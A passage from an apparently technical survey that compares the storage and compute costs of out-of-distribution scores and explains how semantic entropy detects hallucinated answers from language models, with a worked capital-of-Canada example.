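The feature-based scores differ mainly in storage. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a thousand class means and a covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes. The nearest-neighbour score needs about 10 gigabytes to store the features of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, or less if an engineer keeps only a sample. Zhang and colleagues timed the scores on batches of 200 images and found that computing confidence added very little time, while the nearest-neighbour score was among those that can slow inference by orders of magnitude.

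Ensembles are harder to justify for large pretrained networks. Few engineers can pretrain a network with seven billion weights even once, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer several times produces members that hardly disagree. A Mahalanobis score, by contrast, needs one extra pass through the labelled data.

### Entropy in language models

A language model can word the same free-text answer in many ways, which inflates the ordinary entropy (*HalluScan*, 2026). Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply one another, and computing the entropy over the groups. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of Canada. The answers "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa" have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, if each wording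 counts separately, but they form one group with a semantic entropy of zero. Two answers of Toronto, one of Montreal and one of Vancouver form three groups with an entropy of 1.04 nats, which suggests that the model is making up its answer. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026), so it takes several times as much computation as generating one. Like the entropy of a unanimous ensemble, it also misses consistent errors, since a model that answers "Toronto" every time has a semantic entropy of zero.
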